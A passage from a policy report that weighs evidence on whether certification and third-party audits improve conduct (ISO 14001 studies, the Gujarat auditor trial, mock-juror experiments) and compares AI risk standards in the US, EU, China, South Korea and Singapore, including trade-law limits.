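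The adjustment made the effect larger because plants with problems were often the ones that certified. Plants with low emissions were the least likely to certify. Plants that inspectors visited often were more likely to certify, and plants with a mixed compliance record were more likely to do so than those that had always or never complied. The simple comparison may therefore have understated the benefit.

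That is plausible, but it means that most of the 7.7 points come from the statistical model and depend on its assumptions. One of these is that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to certify. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that US clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting procedures, not amounts of pollution. But a plant with high emissions may still have more equipment that can break down. Potoski and Prakash found a similar effect without this assumption, but the model then relied entirely on an assumption about how the unobserved differences between plants are distributed.

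The data have other weaknesses. A plant certified late in 2001 counted as certified for the whole two years, although it had no certificate for most of the months measured. Regulators decided which plants were out of compliance, and they may have given certified plants the benefit of the doubt, since all nine regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed regarded ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment. The simple averages are also inconsistent, because the paper also gives 11.4 per cent as the average for the entire sample, which is impossible if the uncertified plants, 96 per cent of the total, averaged 12.5 per cent.

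A companion study of more than 3,000 plants, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Emissions are a better measure of harm than a regulator's list of violations, but the plants had still chosen whether to certify, so certification may not have caused the difference.

In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu list four studies that found no relationship between adopting ISO 14001 and environmental performance, and several more that found no significant evidence of one. They suggest that the effect may depend on how much a plant already pollutes, because some heavy polluters may certify mainly to reduce public pressure and avoid inspections.

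Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, offer another explanation for the mixed results. A company that wants a certificate for its reputation can do enough to satisfy the auditor without changing its daily work much. They found that plants' environmental performance differed with how thoroughly they had put ISO 14001 into practice. Ferrón Vílchez (2016) reports their finding that plants with poor implementation did not differ significantly from plants that had never adopted the standard.

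If so, the average effect of a certificate depends on how many holders take it seriously, and that number could vary between countries, industries and years. The study also has a selection problem, since managers decided how thoroughly to implement the standard. Those who implemented it thoroughly may have run cleaner plants for other reasons.

A hospital choosing between two certified suppliers of sepsis tools would face the same difficulty. Both would have the same certificate, even if one retested its tool after every update and the other only kept tidy records.

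### The auditor trial in Gujarat

An auditor could expose companies that get certified without changing their practices, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. The experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had required highly polluting plants since 1996 to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's Pollution Control Board.

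The board recertified audit teams every two years, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke a firm's certification for filing false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently hadn't taken all the readings they reported.

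The researchers worked with the board and included all 473 plants they identified as eligible in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of these into a new system for two years, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
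- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more than the others.

The engineers also visited a sample of plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

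Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants where their pay didn't depend on pleasing the client. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

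About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily have been due to chance.

Pollution fell without much change in compliance because the worst polluters made most of the reductions, and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The board's most severe measures were warning a plant that it would be closed and cutting off its utilities. It used them in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 per cent where a reading was more than ten times the limit.

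The trial's main weakness is that every plant in the new system got all the changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the fall in pollution. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine. Two years may also be too short for auditors and the engineers checking them to start colluding.

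Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. This estimate depends on uncertain values for the damage pollution does, and the evidence that the system made auditors more honest is considerably stronger.

### How mock jurors judge accepted practice

Appeals courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but their rulings don't show how much weight jurors give it. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people different versions of the same story and asking who is to blame. Random assignment makes selection bias much less of a problem.

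For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and a doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every story, and participants judged whether the doctor should be liable.

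When the AI system recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Participants seem to have treated the AI system's advice as a second benchmark alongside the profession's own standard.

This suggests that a written recommendation can influence jurors even when it departs from custom, which would help a plaintiff who accused a developer of ignoring the AI RMF. But a recommendation about one patient is much more specific than anything in the AI RMF. Participants also decided alone after reading a short story, whereas real jurors hear from experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence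 Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some legal systems court-appointed experts determine liability instead of lay jurors.

Knowing that harm occurred can also change how people judge a precaution. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and asked others, who were told that a flood had happened, whether the city had been negligent not to. About three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution, but most of the second group found the city negligent. A company that reasonably judged a risk to be small under the AI RMF could likewise be found negligent if the harm then occurred.

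A company that records how much risk it accepts might fare worse in court. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, found that mock jurors tended to punish companies for having weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save, even when the analysis was sound. If real jurors react the same way to a documented risk tolerance, a company's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible.

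### Applying the findings to AI

The evidence on auditors' pay is the easiest to apply to AI, because the conflict of interest doesn't depend on the technology. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays the firm that decides whether it gets one. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Accreditation bodies supervise many certifiers, but this may not remove the conflict, since Gujarat's auditors also had a supervisor.

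This evidence does not show that AI certifiers are dishonest. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor judges whether a company's procedures are adequate and has few numbers to falsify. Leniency in such judgments would be harder to prove than a false pollution reading, and some auditors might be lenient without realising it.

Checking an auditor's work is harder for AI than for pollution. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney or outlet and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. A second team could recheck an audit of a sepsis tool by running the same version on the same patient records, if the supplier had kept both. If the supplier had updated the tool, nobody could tell whether a different result came from the update or from a careless first audit. For dangers that have no agreed test, such as loss of control over a model, two teams could disagree without either being wrong.

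Random assignment would also need adjusting. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a lot of time to learn about a client, as they surely would with a frontier developer. They also note that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with only a few firms, but add that recent US history shows this incentive is not enough without regulatory oversight.

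Honest audits might change little if nobody acts on them. In Gujarat, the regulator had cut off utilities at about one in ten of the plants in the year before the trial. A company that loses its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may lose some customers, but it can usually keep selling its product. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if environmental law were weaker. The plants they studied had detailed legal duties that a good management system could help them meet. An AI developer in most of the United States has far fewer such duties, so the same kind of system may have less effect on what it does.

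The most serious AI risks may never produce enough data for studies like these. If each of 12 frontier developers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, researchers would expect to wait about 83 years for the first one. They would have to study smaller failures, such as security breaches, but a company that is good at preventing those may not be good at preventing a catastrophe. Common failures are easier to study. For example, hospitals could compare missed sepsis cases under certified and uncertified suppliers within a few years.

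Even that might be slow for the AI industry. Potoski and Prakash published their results nine years after ISO 14001 appeared, and few AI models stay on the market nearly that long. A company's routines for testing and releasing models change less often than the models themselves, so researchers could track over several generations whether it tests every release and whether bad results ever delay one.

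A regulator or accreditation body could also repeat the Gujarat trial by randomly assigning auditors to some of the companies seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and having a second team recheck part of the auditors' work. Illinois could do the same for its coming audits of frontier developers if legislators gave it the power. That might make the auditors more honest, but with perhaps a dozen developers to compare, the state would have little chance of measuring the effect.

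## Comparisons of AI risk standards across jurisdictions

A company that sells one AI system in Chicago, Munich and Shanghai has to deal with different reference documents in each place. The main documents share a lot of vocabulary, but they differ on whose losses count as risk and who decides how much risk is acceptable. If they all had much the same requirements, any of them could become a worldwide benchmark.

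### Whose risk counts

| Document | What counts as risk | Whom it protects | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF (US) | How likely an event is and how large its consequences are | People, organisations and the environment | Voluntary activities, with a risk tolerance the organisation sets |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (international) | The effect of uncertainty, good or bad | The organisation, but also individuals and society | A management system that an auditor can certify |
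| prEN 18228 (EU draft) | How likely harm is and how severe it would be | People's health, safety and fundamental rights | A risk process for each AI system, with objective criteria for acceptable risk |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (China) | Dangers in the technology, in its use and in its wider social effects | Individuals, society and the state | Voluntary countermeasures, graded by level of risk |

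The American and European definitions of risk look almost identical, but NIST counts a company's own losses, such as damage to its reputation, as well as harm to other people. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Under the draft, damage to property counts only when it can affect someone's health, safety or rights.

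Suppose a bank's lending model wrongly rejects 500 creditworthy applicants a year, and the bank loses $200 in profit on each, or $100,000 in total. If correcting the error would cost $400,000 a year, a manager who considers only the bank's objectives will leave the model alone. Under the European approach, the model's provider must first consider the risk to the applicants. Under an October 2025 draft of a related standard, reproduced in part in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the severity of a risk to fundamental rights depends on how many people it affects, whether the harm can be remedied, and whether the victims are children or other especially vulnerable people.

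### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for the EU

In January 2024 the law firm DLA Piper (2024) told clients that CEN and CENELEC would probably adopt ISO/IEC 42001, and that this would make it a harmonised standard. They did adopt it. Slovenia's 2026 catalogue lists ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, with the prefix "EN", which marks a European standard. But it did not become a harmonised standard, because the Commission had asked for something else.

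According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act protects individuals. The international standards also concentrate on how an organisation runs itself, while the act regulates products. The JRC adds that ISO/IEC 23894, the companion standard on risk, cannot support a presumption of conformity because it contains only guidance.

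The international and European documents do differ, but by less than the phrase "risk to the organisation" suggests. Schellman, which certifies companies against the international standard, explains that they have to assess consequences for individuals and society as well as for themselves. ISO and IEC have since added a separate guide to this work, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). A certified bank would therefore have to record how its lending model affects rejected applicants. However, it would still set its own criteria for deciding whether those effects were acceptable, and the standard would let it give its profits a good deal of weight.

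European standards bodies had no ready model either. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to attest that a product respects fundamental rights. Standards committees have much less experience testing whether software respects the right to a fair hearing than testing whether a toy's paint is poisonous.

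### What JTC 21 is writing instead

By September 2024, CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). A Council of the EU document lists those two among five foundational standards, along with quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The committee also plans a guide to how the standards fit together, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, which will contain no requirements.

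The quality management standard came first. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, once the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that JTC 21 was still working on all the other standards. The committee had already missed a second deadline, in August 2025.

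The European standard EN 18286 partly departs from ISO's approach. Its October 2025 draft takes many of its definitions from ISO documents, and one annex matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. But the draft defines "quality" as compliance with the law, whereas ISO 9001 includes what customers expect. A hiring tool that satisfies employers could therefore fail the European standard because it discriminates.

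The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, follows the methods of product safety. A provider first sets criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies dangers from the intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimates how serious they are, and reduces them. In product safety, reducing a danger usually means removing it from the design before relying on safeguards or warnings. The provider then judges the remaining risks, individually and together, and keeps collecting information after the product is on sale.

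The draft European standard requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so, like the AI RMF, it gives no numerical threshold. The JRC had accepted that a standard might be unable to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and asked for clear rules on how providers should choose them.

Providers will still have less freedom than under the AI RMF, because they have to consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft explains as what people currently and generally accept as good practice. A company would find it hard to defend a lenient limit if most of its competitors did better. But a whole industry can be lax, as Learned Hand pointed out in *The T.J. Hooper*. A provider or an authority could also cite ISO/IEC 42001, or even the AI RMF, as evidence of what is generally accepted.

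The text may still change. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a public comment period in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

### China's framework and its numbers

China's main committee for AI safety standards, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), works under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. It published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and a second version followed a year later. Version 2.0 covers technical flaws such as biased models, dangers from how people use AI, and social effects such as lost jobs. It proposes five risk levels based on a system's setting, capability and scale.

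The framework is about as general as the AI RMF, but some of TC260's other documents are far more specific. As Wasi and colleagues note, China requires filings and security assessments for systems that can influence public opinion or social order. In February 2024 TC260 issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which sets out how providers should carry out these assessments. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

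That standard is formally a recommendation. But a company must pass an assessment before it offers a chatbot of this kind to the Chinese public, and the standard describes such an assessment, so the company has little choice but to follow it. This is a clearer case of a voluntary standard becoming a benchmark than any in the United States.

TC260 could set numerical requirements partly because it was dealing with one kind of product and partly because the state had already decided which answers were unacceptable. The 31 risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also inciting people to subvert state power and damaging the country's image, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss a protest may score well.

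A numerical limit can also be weaker than it looks. If 200 of the 1,000 questions concerned discrimination, a chatbot could give unacceptable answers to 100 of them and still reach 90 per cent, provided it answered all the others acceptably.

### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles European law in placing extra duties, including risk management and human oversight, on "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Its safety duties for the most advanced models apply to those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations that also meet other conditions. This threshold follows the American figure, used in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and later in California's SB 53. The EU uses a lower threshold, 10^25, to identify models with systemic risk.

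Korea's penalties are much lower than the EU's. A Korean company faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. Under the EU's act, the most serious violations can bring fines of €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Singapore built a testing kit, AI Verify, which combines questions about a company's procedures with software that measures a model's fairness, robustness and explainability. A buyer in Singapore may learn more about a particular model from these tests than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but would still have to decide whether the model is good enough, because the software has no pass mark.

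### What crosswalks find

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. NIST has published several for the AI RMF, including crosswalks to ISO/IEC 42001, AI Verify and Japan's guidelines for businesses. A company that has documented its testing for one framework can use a crosswalk to find where it might reuse those records for another.

Comparisons of the full texts show considerable overlap. Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, found that the international standards JTC 21 was then considering covered part of what the AI Act requires, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards to fill many of the gaps.

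In its later brief, the JRC found overlap on transparency, where it thought ISO and IEC's work could provide a solid foundation, and on security, where it thought existing standards would help protect the computers on which AI runs. It found much less on attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning a model's training data, and most of what existed was guidance. International documents on data quality did not tie a provider's choices to the risks that provider had identified. The JRC judged that the international approach to risk management itself was very different.

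The percentage of provisions on which two AI risk standards agree is a poor measure of how similar they are, because they could agree on 95 out of 100 and still differ on how much harm to people is acceptable.

### One death under three documents

Even matching provisions can lead to different tests. Suppose a company updates its software for ranking emergency calls. The new version puts a caller who is having a heart attack near the bottom of the queue, and the caller dies.

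Under MANAGE 4.3 of the AI RMF, the company should tell the relevant parties, including affected communities, and follow a documented process for responding. NIST does not set a deadline or name an authority.

ISO/IEC 42001's control on communicating incidents calls for the organisation to document a plan for informing the system's users. An auditor would look for the plan and for signs that staff follow it, so a company whose plan allows 30 days can take that long.

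EN 18286 has a clause on reporting serious incidents, which the October 2025 draft defines to include a person's death. Once the AI Act's duties for this type of system apply, in December 2027, the Act will require the company to report a death to a national authority as soon as it suspects that its software caused the death, and no later than ten days after learning of it.

A company can comply with one of these three provisions and violate another, even though a crosswalk could reasonably put them all in one row. If it told its customers on day 20 but told no authority, it would have kept to its ISO/IEC 42001 plan and broken EU law. The European rule also differs from the others in more than strictness, because a company could meet the European deadline by reporting to the authority on the first day and still violate its own plan by telling no customers.

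### The World Trade Organization's rule

Trade law limits how far governments can depart from international standards. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for technical regulations, which are compulsory requirements for products. A code attached to the agreement contains a similar rule for bodies that write voluntary standards.

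The main exception applies when an international standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective, for example because of differences in climate or geography or fundamental technological problems. The agreement's list of legitimate objectives is open-ended and includes national security, health and safety, and the environment. If a government follows the international standard for one of the listed objectives, the agreement presumes that its regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

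In the best-known dispute, Peru challenged an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, although an international food standard allowed other species to share the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's appeals body held that the complaining country has to show that the international standard would be effective and appropriate for the regulation's purpose, and that Peru had done so.

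A country that challenged the EU's treatment of ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore have to show that the standard could protect people's health, safety and rights in the way the AI Act is meant to. It could cite the standard's impact assessment, but the EU seems to have the stronger argument, which is that the two documents have different aims and that JTC 21 kept the parts of ISO/IEC 42001 it could use.

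Such a case may never arise, because the agreement covers goods, and a chatbot used over the internet is probably a service, for which WTO rules are looser. The appeals body also lost its quorum in December 2019, which has allowed losing governments to block a ruling by appealing.

European standards bodies have their own reasons to prefer international texts. Slides from Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, refer to an "international first" principle and to the Vienna agreement on cooperation between CEN and ISO. JTC 21 can adopt relevant ISO/IEC standards to keep the differences small, according to an article in The European Files.

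The AI RMF has no such standing in trade law because it comes from one country's government, so other governments can ignore it. They have a duty to consider ISO standards, which gives NIST another reason to offer its "zero drafts" to international bodies.

### One baseline or several

One practical reason for a common baseline is the number of existing standards. Faveri and colleagues refer to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on or related to AI, and report that companies are unsure which ones to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance.

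Wasi and colleagues argue that fragmentation across jurisdictions favours big companies, because the cost of repeated assessments is a smaller share of their revenue. Suppose a small company with revenue of $5 million sells in four jurisdictions, and each requires a separate assessment costing $100,000. It spends $400,000, or 8 per cent of its revenue. If the four jurisdictions agreed on 70 per cent of the work, the company would pay $70,000 once for the common part and $30,000 in each jurisdiction for the rest, a total of $190,000. A large developer would save a similar amount, but the saving would be a much smaller share of its revenue.

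Faveri and colleagues also want consistent rules to stop companies from choosing the most convenient jurisdiction. The AI Act limits this risk because it applies to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer that moves to Texas must still comply if it sells in the EU, though it can launch a product in Texas first or keep it out of the EU altogether.

The best argument for having several regimes comes from JTC 21's history. JTC 21, a second committee with a different purpose, questioned a definition of risk that SC 42 had taken for granted. If every government had been obliged to build on ISO/IEC 42001, a definition that suited companies could have spread everywhere without anyone examining it. Questioning the definition also caused a long delay in JTC 21's work.

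Having several regimes also makes it possible to learn which works best. In a few years, researchers could compare incidents at companies that follow EN 18286 with incidents at companies that have only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Both groups would have to record incidents in the same way, so the regimes would need some common definitions.

Wasi and colleagues propose a compromise in which each AI system would carry a machine-readable label with measurements of bias and energy use and a record of where its data came from, and each jurisdiction would set its own limits. They hope government purchasing rules will spread the labels, as they did with inventories of software components in the United States.

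The division of labour is sensible, because measuring an error rate is a technical matter and deciding how many errors people should tolerate is a political one. But the proposal lets a developer choose among several measures of fairness, since no single one is right for every use. Two developers could each choose the measure that makes their own product look best, and a buyer would be unable to compare the products.

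### Evidence that EU or US practice is spreading

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad. Companies may follow them worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several, and other governments may copy them.

There is some evidence that AI companies use one approach to meet several jurisdictions' rules, and that countries copy the EU's. OpenAI wrote one framework to address both the EU's Code of Practice and California's law, and South Korea's act has a structure like the EU's. But a similar list of uses is weak evidence of copying, because any legislature regulating AI would probably worry about hiring, loans and hospitals. Canada's proposed AI act, which Faveri and colleagues describe, died when Parliament was prorogued. The EU has also postponed its own high-risk rules, which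 gives other countries less reason to hurry.

European standards spread more automatically, because CEN's members must adopt each one unchanged as a national standard. These members include seven countries outside the EU, among them the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. The British national catalogue will therefore include EN 18286, although no British law gives it a presumption of conformity.

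The clearest American influence abroad is the figure of 10^26 operations. A legislator would be unlikely to choose exactly that number independently, so its appearance in South Korea is good evidence of borrowing. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that introduced the figure, but the figure remained in use. It did not come from the AI RMF, however. Japan and Singapore worked with NIST on crosswalks to that framework, which shows that they thought it worth matching, but each kept its own document.

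Early US citations of the AI RMF also proved a poor guide to its influence. Baker McKenzie's *United States*, written in 2024, named Biden's order, Colorado's AI Act and a California bill on frontier models as signs of the framework's growing importance. The order and the Colorado act have since been repealed, and California's governor vetoed the bill. Of the firm's main examples, only California's guidelines for the state's own purchase and use of generative AI were not repealed or vetoed.

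ISO/IEC 42001 has been formally adopted more widely than anything from Washington or Brussels. India adopted it unchanged in July 2024, according to the foreword to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Australia sells a national edition, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), and China has an identical national standard. This kind of adoption requires little of a government, though, because a standards body just publishes the text under a national number, and companies don't have to change anything they do.
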